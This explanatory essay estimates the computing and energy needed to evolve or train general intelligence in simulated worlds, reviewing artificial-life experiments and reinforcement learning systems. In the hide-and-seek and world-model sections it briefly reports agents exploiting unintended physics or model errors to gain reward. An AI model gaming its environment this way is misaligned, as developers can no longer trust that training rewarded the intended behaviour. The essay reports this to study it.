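|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 16 hours | 1 minute | 0.2 seconds |
| 10^35 | 190 years | 10 weeks | 5 hours |
| 10^41 | 190 million years | 190,000 years | 530 years |
| 10^45 | 1.9 trillion years | 1.9 billion years | 5 million years |

If each FLOP takes 100 erasures instead of 1,000, the figures for the Landauer limit fall by a factor of ten, and 10^41 FLOP takes 53 years of the world's energy. Running the computer at 3 kelvin reduces the minimum a hundredfold, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy to pump out the heat as the cooling saved. The limit applies only to erasing information, and in principle a computer could avoid most erasures by running its calculations reversibly, though nobody has built a reversible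 computer near the scale of a data centre.

The limit for conventional chips also undermines the longest waits in the earlier table. On a fixed budget, a run of 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable after 82 years only if a dollar then buys 10^14 times as much computing as now. But conventional chips can become only about 1,000 times more efficient, and after that the electricity bill stops falling. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 10^41 FLOP on the best possible conventional chips would take about 10^18 dollars' worth of electricity, more than 10,000 times the world's present annual output. A hundred-year forecast therefore depends on either a new kind of computer or a source of energy far cheaper and larger than any in use now.

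Over the next few years, the question is how quickly utilities can build power stations. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI was using tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If this continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, close to the average of 120 gigawatts that all of American industry used in 2025. Ostrovsky thinks the supply will probably keep up because energy costs little compared with chips, and developers can run gas turbines on site or spread one training run over several data centres.

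Doubling can't go on for long, though. Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. Six doublings would take them to 96% of that year's total.

If a state gave 100 gigawatts to a single project for a year, the project would have 3 × 10^18 joules, enough for about 3 × 10^30 FLOP with present technology. At the limit for conventional chips, the same energy would be enough for 3 × 10^33 FLOP, close to the 2 × 10^33 that a fixed budget would buy in 25 years. Running the project for ten years would give ten times the computation. Money and power would therefore limit computation in the middle of the century to roughly the same amount, seven or eight orders of magnitude below 10^41 FLOP.

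### Winfield's million lives

The roboticist Alan Winfield reached a pessimistic conclusion by a different method. He had a hunch that the energy needed to evolve human-equivalent AI might be enough to rule out the approach, and he put the cost in a formula:

*E* = *g* × *p* × *e*

Here *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the number of candidates in each, and *e* is the energy it takes to simulate and test one candidate.

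Winfield estimated *e* from his simulated robot with a nematode-sized nervous system, which took about 9 joules an hour to run. A human brain has some 85 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 connections. Winfield reckoned that simulating a brain this complex could take 10^10 to 10^12 times as much energy as the worm-sized network, and probably more, because cleverer creatures need longer tests. He put *e* at 0.1 exajoules. At his scaling factors, that would run one candidate for between 15 months and 127 years, so it can reasonably be treated as the energy needed to simulate one human lifetime.

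Then he multiplied by a million to cover the generations, the population, other species evolving alongside, and reruns after failed attempts. The total was 100,000 exajoules, or about 200 years of the world's energy use. He called the factor of a million very optimistic.

Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used. He added up the food energy of seven ancestral species, from single-celled organisms to hominids, to get a lower bound of about 8,000 exajoules over 3.5 billion years. For an upper bound, he counted all the solar energy available to living things, which came to 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules. His estimate for artificial evolution is only about 12 times the lower bound.

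Current chips lower his result by five orders of magnitude. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure Cotra uses, and each candidate lives for 20 years, one life takes 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6.3 × 10^11 joules at present efficiency. That is about 160,000 times less than 0.1 exajoules. A million lives take 6.3 × 10^29 FLOP and 0.63 exajoules, less than half of what the world's data centres used in 2024, and would cost around $200 billion today. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest will reach this size in about four years.

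Better hardware explains only part of the difference. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, 9 joules an hour is enough for 2.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, about 250,000 times what Cotra allows for a nematode's nervous system. Much of the energy in Winfield's simulation probably went into simulating the robot's body and surroundings and into the ordinary overheads of the program. By scaling up the whole figure, he assumed that all of these grow along with the brain, but a creature with a trillion times as many connections as a worm does not need a simulated environment a trillion times as large. If a brain needs the 10^18 FLOP/s or more of some detailed models, though, the estimated requirement rises again by at least three of those five orders of magnitude.

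So Winfield's energy argument fails on its own numbers, but only because the factor of a million was so generous. A hundred candidates, a hundred generations, ten species and ten attempts already make a million. The larger foraging experiment had ten times as many lives, and those creatures needed only to find food. The remaining 11 orders of magnitude between Winfield's updated total and 10^41 come entirely from the number of lives:

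| Human-length lives simulated | Total FLOP | World energy use, with present data centres | World energy use, at the limit for conventional chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 6 × 10^29 | 10 hours | 40 seconds |
| A billion | 6 × 10^32 | 14 months | 10 hours |
| A trillion | 6 × 10^35 | 1,200 years | 14 months |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^40 | 120 million years | 120,000 years |

If simulated evolution takes a million lives, it could be done in the early 2030s. If it takes a billion, it might be affordable within 25 years. A trillion would need a large share of the world's energy, even on the best conventional chips. Nobody knows which number is closest, because it depends on how efficiently the program searches and what it starts with.

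Suppose, for example, that a program only had to repeat the last 6 million years of evolution, from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees to modern humans. With 20-year generations and 10,000 creatures alive at a time, that is 300,000 generations and 3 billion lives. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the total is about 2 × 10^33 FLOP, almost exactly what the fixed budget would buy in 25 years.

But the programmer would have to begin with a working artificial ape and a good enough world for it to live in. The generations also have to run one after another, so to finish in ten years, the computer would have to simulate each 20-year life in about 17 minutes, 600,000 times faster than real time. Each of the 10,000 brains would then need the equivalent of 600,000 H100s working in sync.

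## What has simulated evolution produced as computers got faster?

Over three decades, researchers have evolved digital creatures that swim, forage, hunt and live off one another, but none with the general abilities of a crow or an octopus. Computers became several hundred thousand times faster in that time, so these results are some evidence of what extra computing power does for simulated evolution.

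### The first digital creatures

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990. In it, short computer programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program, and copying errors supplied the variation. Parasites soon evolved. These shorter programs had lost their copying instructions and reproduced by running a neighbour's. Avida, a later system, also evolves self-copying programs.

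Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, notes that Tierra and Avida produced parasitism, symbiosis and cooperation, and concludes that evolution has the same creative force in a computer as in biology. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The parasites were a surprise, but they were still short copying programs, and no digital ecosystem has evolved anything like an animal.

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures along with the networks that controlled them. The creatures were built from jointed blocks and evolved to swim, walk, jump and follow a light, because Sims's fitness functions rewarded those abilities. A run with 300 creatures and 100 generations took about three hours on a Connection Machine CM-5 with 32 processors. The machine's peak speed was roughly 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, so the run used at most 4 × 10^13 FLOP.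 An H100 could do that much arithmetic in about a twentieth of a second.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, from the same period, gave its creatures colour vision and neural networks that learned during their lives. Once a population could sustain itself, Polyworld no longer needed a fitness function, because creatures that found food and mates left offspring. The creatures evolved to circle food, follow one another and run from attackers.

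Alastair Channon's Geb, from the late 1990s, also relied on natural selection. Its creatures move around a flat world, and their genes control how their neural networks grow. Whether a creature reproduces depends on its encounters with others, so selection pressures change as the population changes. Channon saw creatures following, fighting, fleeing from and mimicking each other.

### How to tell whether evolution has stopped

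Many simulations produce something interesting and then stop producing anything new. Researchers want *open-ended evolution*, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as continually producing new and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. Some definitions require only continuing novelty. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that there is still no full consensus on the definition, and that some measures make sense only in Avida.

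The best-known test, by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard, measures how long genes stay in use. A gene that remains in use for many generations is probably useful, so the program gives each gene a score that rises for as long as the gene persists. Useless genes can also last a long time by luck, so the program runs a "shadow" population in which survival is random and uses it to set the score that a gene must beat. An evolving system passes if useful new genes keep arriving and the total score keeps rising without any apparent limit. Life on Earth passes when researchers apply the test to families of species in the fossil record instead of genes.

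Channon (2001) reported in *Passing the ALife test* that Geb was the first artificial system to pass that test. He added that the most prudent next step was to look for weaknesses in the test. One problem was that the shadow population drifted away from the real one, which made the comparison less and less fair. Channon's improved version resets the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals. Geb passed that version too, and by 2019 it was still the only artificial system to have done so.

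Passing the test shows that useful genes keep accumulating, but gives little information about what the creatures can do. Channon admits that Geb's behaviour is hard to interpret, so nobody can tell what many of the later genes do.

### What a bigger world bought in Geb

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019), Channon measured how complexity changes with the size of the simulation. He used square worlds with sides of 10, 20, 40 and 80 cells, and allowed each creature at most 20, 40, 80 or 160 neurons. He ran each combination 20 times. The runs took years and included billions of births. He measured complexity as the number of different genes that helped build the neural network of the most complex creature.

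Enlarging the world alone soon stopped helping, and so did raising the neuron limit alone. When Channon increased both together, complexity kept rising up to the largest size he tried. But it rose only with the logarithm of the size:

complexity ≈ *a* + *b* × log(*size*)

Here *size* is the smaller of the world's length and the neuron limit, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of both limits therefore adds the same amount of complexity, however complex the creatures already are.

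Doubling the length of the world makes room for four times as many creatures and lets each have twice as many neurons. Using all that capacity takes at least eight times as much computing, so a million times more computing allows only six or seven doublings. On a fixed budget, with performance per dollar rising 49% a year, another doubling becomes affordable about every five years. Exponential growth in computing would therefore produce steady growth in complexity, with no sudden take-off.

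Channon thinks this would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than any yet seen in artificial life. He thinks complexity will "almost certainly" have to grow faster than logarithmically to produce anything comparable to nature within a feasible time, and he calls how to achieve this an open question. He suggests looking at major transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals, because some innovations make later evolution more productive. Geb has never produced such a transition, so its formula can't rule out a jump in complexity if one occurred.

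*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's study as evidence that computing power at least partly limits artificial life. That is a fair reading, since complexity stopped rising when he held the limits fixed. But the study also shows that each increase in computing adds little complexity.

### Sixty thousand foragers

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment of this kind. Populations reached more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers. That is about one to three times the number of connections in a nematode's nervous system, although an artificial connection is much simpler than a real one.

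The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and "biomass", which they use to build offspring. They can move, eat, attack, rest and reproduce. An agent that has collected enough resources can copy itself, with a small random change to every number in its network. The program gives no rewards and sets no goals.

One set of experiments simulated a beach. Early on, agents wander out of the sea, fail to find their way back and die, leaving their biomass on land, so the sea gradually runs out of biomass and the population shrinks. Any lineage that can walk inland, eat and return to the water then has a rich food supply to itself. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour "mining", and count it as having evolved when the biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

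Some agents had a compass and others didn't. Each combination had four runs of up to two million time steps:

| Cells per side | Starting population | Mining evolved, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mining evolved, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
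| 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Larger worlds made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. Without a compass, mining evolved on the beach only once, in the largest world.

Mining evolved more reliably in a few large worlds than in many small ones with the same total area, so extra chances for a lucky mutation don't fully explain the advantage of a large world. Bejjani and colleagues tested this by dividing the same total area and starting population into 4, 16 or 64 separate worlds. With a compass, mining evolved in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but in the 64 small ones it was unreliable and many populations died out. A larger population is less likely to die out, and a successful lineage takes longer to spread across a larger world, which preserves variety. This matters for anyone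 planning to use more computers, because the easy way to do that is to run many separate copies of a small world.

In a further 192 runs, giving the agents a compass did more than enlarging the world to raise the rate at which mining appeared. Going from 128 to 512 cells a side, or 16 times the area, raised the rate about sixfold. The compass added only a few hundred parameters to each network but raised the rate about 35-fold, though the uncertainty is wide (14 to 89). The researchers supplied the compass, so evolution didn't have to invent it.

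In an ocean world of 1,024 cells a side, agents that could see a patch of seven by seven cells also did much better than blind agents. Their population averaged 63,000, compared with 23,000 for blind agents, and they made 0.73 kills per attack, compared with 0.24. The larger world supported more agents and made the results more consistent from run to run, but it didn't make sighted agents better hunters. In a world of only 128 cells a side, they already made 0.78 kills per attack.

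Bejjani and colleagues suggest that ecological pressure in rich worlds may offer a natural path to increasingly intelligent agents. Their experiments show that scale helps simple skills evolve reliably, but they do not report tools, language or planning. The agents couldn't have learned from experience, because their networks had no memory and stayed the same from birth to death.

### Fourteen hours on one chip

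The largest beach runs took about ten hours on a single H100. The ocean runs, with populations of over 60,000, took about 14 hours.

A network with 22,529 parameters needs about 45,000 FLOP to choose one action. With 63,000 agents and two million steps, all their decisions take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. In 14 hours, an H100 working at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform 5 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 9,000 times as much. The rest of the chip's time went into simulating the world, moving data and waiting. Each agent has a different network, so the chip has to fetch new parameters for each one, which is much slower than reusing one network.

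GPT-6 Astra's training run took about 19 million times as much computing as one H100 chip could do in the simulation's 14 hours. The agents' decisions alone used less than a hundred-billionth as much computing as that training run. Based on New Carlisle's construction cost spread over five years, 14 hours on one H100 would cost about $16 before electricity.

So nobody has tested what simulated evolution could do with frontier-scale computing power. The H100's capacity over 14 hours is about a million times the most that Sims's three-hour run could have used, but that is still far too little computation for the lack of intelligent creatures to prove much. If one world could spread across the whole New Carlisle site without slowing down, it could hold about 44 billion of these agents, while Earth has 200 million times as many insects.

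### More agents, mixed results

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried to skip the early stages of evolution. They gave agents basic movement and perception from the start, assuming that agents don't need to evolve these before they can develop culture and technology. The simulated world also contains robots that agents can program by sending them messages. The researchers proved that these robots could carry out any computation in an infinitely large world. They also designed some useful robots by hand, including some that fertilise land and others that carry agents around.

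A run lasted 65,536 steps on one A100 chip. With 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began to change the land in diagonal stripes that produced more food, and the robots moved along the stripes and helped. Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. The stripes later collapsed and energy use fell. The agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages over time, which shows that the messages had some influence but not that they meant anything.

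The team then varied the number of agents. No meaningful patterns appeared with 32, while larger populations produced the stripes. But with 256, the population went through booms and busts as it exhausted its main food source, the land became less fertile, and the agents almost stopped responding to messages. More computing changed the outcome but didn't consistently improve it. The results also varied greatly with the starting conditions, so differences between single runs may be partly due to chance.

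Evolution can find far less than a simulated world allows. The robots in JaxLife could in principle perform any calculation, but the agents used them to help grow food.

Two projects from 2026 address other weaknesses. In *Evolving Many Worlds*, Berdica, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried to stop simulations from freezing, dissolving into noise or being taken over by one species. They used Petri Dish, a system in which several neural networks compete for the cells of a grid and learn by gradient descent to take more territory. They ran 30 of these worlds at once and scored each on how differently it behaved from past worlds and how different it looked from the others. Every five rounds, the program replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds.

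Over 500 rounds, selecting whole worlds for novelty produced travelling spirals, blobs that changed shape as they moved, and clusters that sent out small groups of cells to colonise distant areas. The original system, with fixed settings, produced noise. A search of random settings with the same amount of computing did less well than selection, finding regular cycles.

The evidence for growing complexity is weaker. Berdica and colleagues measured complexity with a score that is zero for both perfect order and pure noise. The score settled at an average of about 0.21, which shows that the worlds stayed varied and structured, but not that they became more complex. The program also selected for novelty directly, so continuing novelty is less surprising than it would be under natural selection. The researchers acknowledge that their flat grid oversimplifies the physical limits that drive innovation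 in nature, and that the image-recognition model used for scoring may favour what looks novel to people. They hope to try larger grids and more agents.

*Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on physics. Its creatures are flexible chains that swim through a simulated fluid. Rewarding distance mostly produced creatures that swam with a wave-like motion, and also rewarding energy collected from the water encouraged them to seek food. A search for variety found many other ways of swimming. In tests with up to 500,000 particles on one graphics processor, doubling the number of particles only doubled the running time. In simulators that compare every pair of particles, doubling the number quadruples the work.

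Sims's creatures could already swim in 1994. Microcosmos simulates water much more realistically and is mainly intended as a tool for larger experiments. Its creatures do not yet live together, reproduce or die of their own accord. Tensen and colleagues plan to add interactions between creatures, and expect to need some form of birth, death and self-assembly. They hope that large amounts of computing will then advance artificial life as they have advanced the rest of AI.

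### The world as the bottleneck

Clune has a different explanation for why these simulations level off. In nearly all of them, a researcher designs the world and its rules and hopes that competition between the agents will keep producing new challenges. Clune argues that it will eventually stop doing so, because the non-living part of the world never changes. For example, a program that only plays virtual football will never learn to write poetry, however long it plays.

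His alternative, which he calls an *AI-generating algorithm*, would automatically search for the neural network's architecture, learning rules, and training environments. He considers the environments the hardest part and the least studied.

It is not obvious how the program should choose those environments. Rewarding agents directly for intelligence would fail, because early agents would all score zero. Clune repeats an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. The scores would give no guidance until the bacteria were about as clever as a child. A reward can also favour small improvements that lead to a dead end.

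At the Santa Fe workshop that Millhouse and colleagues describe, Stanley presented a way around this. He evolved mazes together with the agents that solved them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one agent solved it. Only a limited number of agents could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they couldn't all rely on the easiest one. Both populations became more complex and more varied. But Stanley pointed out that even the elaborate environments were still only mazes, and he called the lack of richness in simulated environments a major limit on existing methods.

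Clune's hope of reproducing natural evolution with less computation also depends on knowing which of its features to keep. Millhouse and colleagues list candidates such as major transitions, coevolution between competing species, mutations with no immediate effect, and the complex way genes build bodies. They say researchers do not understand well enough which of these matter or how to put them into a useful algorithm. For now, faster computers mostly run the same limited worlds on a larger scale, but if Clune's approach works, growth in computing could quickly start to produce better results.

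The evidence therefore suggests that both computing power and design limit simulated evolution, but that design limits it more. Geb and the beach experiments improved with size. But Geb's gains shrank relative to the computing they needed, a compass helped more than a much larger world, and JaxLife's largest population did worse in several ways than its smaller ones. Large experiments would still be worth running, since a new kind of behaviour might appear only at a scale nobody has tried.

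### Why nobody evolves software from scratch

If simulated evolution could find complex designs in practice, it should be able to write useful computer programs. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the field and found no case in which it had written a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

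The results Yampolskiy found were far more modest. One system needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", followed by some random characters. It needed 6,057,200 generations to produce one that printed "I love all humans", more than a thousand times as many for a text about eight times as long. Even printing text is an easy case, since a program can earn credit for each correct letter. An earlier review that he quotes had found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

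He also offers an indirect argument. If evolutionary algorithms kept producing interesting results, scientists would leave them running indefinitely, and the most complex digital organism would be famous. Neither has happened. Channon's runs lasted for years, but they are unusual, and few people outside the field have heard of Geb.

Yampolskiy considers several explanations. He thinks it very unlikely that thousands of researchers have all programmed evolution incorrectly. He also doubts that the environments are too simple, because the internet and online worlds such as Second Life are highly complex. His argument about environments is the weakest, because a complex world helps evolution only if it rewards small steps towards greater ability, and Second Life does not reward an evolving program for such steps.

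One of the two causes he settles on is a lack of computing power. He quotes Mahoney's estimate that evolution performed about 10^50 operations, counting the copying of DNA and the making of proteins, and stored 10^37 bits. Mahoney put the world's computers at 10^20 operations per second and 10^22 bits. If capacity grew tenfold every five years, they would catch up in about 2080. That date is about right for storage, but computers could not perform 10^50 operations within a year until about 2130.

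The other cause is that working programs are rare and isolated. Changing one character in a program will usually stop it working, so there is often no path of small improvements from one useful program to a better one. This is a more fundamental problem than a shortage of computing. Suppose the next improvement needs one particular line of 20 characters, each of which can be any of 100 symbols. Random changes would need about 10^40 attempts to find it, and every extra character would multiply that by 100. In practice many different lines might work, but growth in computing can't keep up with that kind of increase for long.

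Living things avoid much of this difficulty because their genes direct growth, so Yampolskiy's evidence is strongest against evolving ordinary computer code. Neural networks tolerate mutations better than such code does, which is one reason the foraging agents could evolve.

### Letting a language model propose the mutations

Since 2022, researchers have worked around the problem of broken programs by having a language model write the mutations. The system keeps a collection of programs with their scores, shows some of the better ones to the model and asks for an improved version. It then runs the new program, scores it automatically and keeps it if it does well.

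In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues used this method to produce hundreds of thousands of working programs, each of which built a simulated walking robot. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) found a solution to the eight-dimensional cap set problem, a puzzle in combinatorics, that was larger than any known before. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

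These programs easily pass Yampolskiy's one-hour test. They don't meet his other conditions, because people always supply the scoring test and usually a starting program, and the language model was trained on an enormous amount of human-written code.

That knowledge makes the search efficient. If a language model wrote the right 20-character line once in a thousand attempts, it would need 37 orders of magnitude fewer attempts than random typing. That is a larger reduction than the 30 orders of magnitude that Shulman and Bostrom thought a rerun of evolution might need. But as with AlphaStar, much of the reduction comes from human data, so the search isn't a success for simulation alone.

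The method could still help with the problem that Clune considers hardest. A language model can propose new environments as well as new programs. Aki and colleagues (2024), cited by Bejjani and colleagues, use one to evolve increasingly complex environments for training agents. In *TerraLingua*, the inhabitants are language models that share a world without any set objective. Such worlds may keep producing new behaviour for much longer than Geb or Tierra, but their inhabitants start with the language and much of the knowledge that simulated evolution was supposed to produce.

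## What have agents that learn in simulated worlds achieved?

Agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds have become better than any human at chess and Go, and some now control real robots. None has reached general intelligence this way from scratch. Today's most capable AI systems also practise in artificial environments, but only after learning from vast amounts of human writing. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, want AI to learn from its own experience instead. Each has founded a company to build such AI, but their plans reflect different views on whether simulation can supply that experience.

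### A direction for every parameter

*Policy gradient* methods make gradient descent usable in a simulated world by tracing only what happens inside the agent's network. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the program can calculate exactly how each parameter affects those probabilities. After the agent tries an action, the program shifts every parameter to make that action more likely if things went better than expected, or less likely if they went worse.

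In symbols, the direction that raises the expected total reward *J* fastest is

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σ *A* × ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*) ]

Here *θ* stands for all the network's parameters, and *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ gives a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. *A*, the *advantage*, is how much better the action turned out than expected. Σ adds up the steps of a trial, and E takes the average over many trials.

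In the earlier example, the foraging creature valued the fork in the path at 2, went left, and got a result worth 3.7, so the advantage is 1.7. Suppose one parameter controls the probability of going left, which starts at 50%. With the usual formula for turning a parameter into a probability, the slope of the probability's logarithm is 0.5. If the step size is 0.1, the parameter rises by 0.1 × 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.085, and the probability of going left rises to about 52%. A real program does this for millions of parameters at every step.

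How much computing learning by gradients saves, compared with selection, depends on the task. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari video games with a relative of evolutionary algorithms, which changed all the parameters at random at once and moved towards the changes that scored well. On most of the games, this method needed three to ten times as much play as a policy gradient method to do equally well. But it calculated no gradients, so it needed only about a third of the computing for the same amount of play. In total, it used at most about three times as much computing, far less than the factor of 100,000 that the number of parameters might suggest.

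One reason is that a policy gradient from a single life is very noisy, since any particular action may have contributed little to a good result. Gradients save much more when every step gives a reliable signal, as when a language model learns to predict the next word.

### Chess, hide-and-seek and XLand

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with random play and the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It played against itself, using a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. It then adjusted the network to predict each game's result and to favour the moves the search had favoured. The network therefore received detailed feedback on each position, even though each game had only one result.

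AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. After four hours, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations in nine hours, about 60,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra's training run used. Silver and Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game, and what the chess network learned did not help the Go network.

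Agents in a richer simulated world can learn skills that their reward doesn't specify. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI put two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders gained a point if they were all out of sight and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Reaching that stage took 132 million games and 31.7 billion time steps, which the computers ran in 34 hours.

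Later, the seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and ride it over the walls, which the designers hadn't known their physics allowed. The hiders responded by locking every box in place. Baker and colleagues then tested the agents on five new tasks, such as counting objects and building from a plan. Having played hide-and-seek helped the agents learn three of the tasks somewhat better, but gave no clear benefit on the other two.

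In 2021, DeepMind tried to train agents with more general abilities by varying their tasks. Its simulated playground, XLand, could generate a vast number of landscapes and games, with goals such as holding one object while keeping another out of an opponent's sight. The training program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. Together, the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the final generation took 200 billion training steps.

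These agents earned some reward on nearly all of the new XLand games in DeepMind's tests, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they didn't know what to do, they often moved objects around until something worked. This is much closer to general ability than AlphaZero's skill at chess, and it supports Clune's view that varied environments matter. But every game was about moving around and arranging simple objects, so XLand couldn't have taught an agent to read or do chemistry.

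Silver and Sutton call the period that produced such agents the "era of simulation". Its successes also include poker, StarCraft II, racing games and cooling data centres. They conclude that these agents never moved from simulations, where a problem has one precisely defined reward, to reality, where problems are open-ended and rewards are hard to define. Researchers then turned to language models, which could do a far wider range of tasks because their training data contained examples of those tasks.

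### The reality gap

Testing an agent on a real robot directly measures how much performance it loses outside its simulation, a loss researchers call the *reality gap*. In 2018, OpenAI trained a network in simulation to control a robot hand, which had to turn a block to one target position after another without dropping it. A typical run reached 50 targets in simulation, the most the test allowed, and 13 with the real hand.

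A network trained in one fixed simulation did much worse, typically reaching none. The better network learned through *domain randomisation*, in which the program keeps changing features of the simulation, such as friction, weight and lighting. A network that can cope with all the variations has a good chance of coping with reality too. Training this way took about 100 years of simulated practice, compared with three years in the fixed simulation, but thousands of processor cores completed it in 50 hours.

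The following year, OpenAI's robot hand learned to handle a Rubik's cube after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. It succeeded in 60% of attempts with moderately scrambled cubes and 20% with the hardest scrambles. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn how to turn them.

More computing therefore narrows the reality gap when designers know what might differ between the simulation and the real world, even if they don't know by how much. It helps less with differences they haven't thought of. The size of the gap also depends on how well the physics can be modelled. The equations of flight are well known, whereas the contact between rubbery fingers and a plastic cube is hard to model. In 2023, a racing drone from the University of Zurich that had learned to fly in simulation won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its designers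 had used recordings of a few real flights to correct the simulator. The human pilots sometimes recovered from a crash, but the drone couldn't because it had never practised that.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, the investor Sonya Huang said that several newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, asked in reply how many engineers it took to build those simulations. He assumed that the engineers had repeatedly trained a car, found that the simulation differed too much from reality, and corrected the simulator. More computing power speeds up the training, but engineers still have to find and fix the simulator's errors.

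### Worlds that nobody programmed

A *world model* could remove some of that work. It is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, given what has happened so far and what the agent does. If its predictions are good enough, an agent can practise inside them.

Google DeepMind's Genie series generates such worlds, and Google sees it as a foundation for training agents. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), the first Genie showed in early 2024 that a network could learn the rules of interactive environments from video alone, without a record of which buttons players pressed. It worked out a small set of possible actions that would explain the changes from one frame to the next. Genie 4 followed in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes photorealistic worlds that the model generates from text and images, and that users can explore and change in real time. In November,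 Google opened it to subscribers of its AI Ultra service (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026).

A simulated world used for training has to respond correctly to the agent's actions, and realistic pictures don't guarantee that. A test from September 2025 measured this more directly. Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a world model, Dreamer 4, on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play. An agent first imitated the recorded players, then improved by practising inside the model, without playing the real game. When the researchers put it into Minecraft, it mined a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 actions, in fewer than 1% of attempts. It was much more reliable at the easier steps along the way.

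Dreamer 4 generated its version of Minecraft in real time on a single graphics processor. If that was an H100, each simulated second took up to 10^15 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times as much as Minecraft itself needs, and it matches Cotra's estimate for a second of human brain activity. Learned worlds are therefore an inefficient way to reproduce a video game, but they become worthwhile for places that nobody knows how to program, such as a cluttered kitchen. Growth in computing will make them much cheaper to run.

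World models can also help real robots. In June 2025, Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it, without a hand-built simulator, to predict the results of their movements, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. However, a world model is limited to what its recordings show, and people chose what to record. An agent that practises for long enough may also exploit the model's mistakes, as the seekers did with their boxes.

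### Practising on real software

Reinforcement learning has had its greatest recent success in programming and mathematical proof, where the reality gap hardly exists. A program that runs correctly in a test environment will usually run correctly elsewhere, and a proof that passes a proof checker is a real proof.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned to write mathematical proofs in this way. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs, which human mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. The proof checker gave it a reliable reward without a human judge, and computing power let it produce about a thousand times as many proofs as it started with.

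Developers train language models in much the same way. They give a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or faulty software and a set of tests, and reward it if its answer is right or the tests pass. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to reason from rewards, without worked examples. Its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The reward training took about 4% as many processor hours as training the underlying language model.

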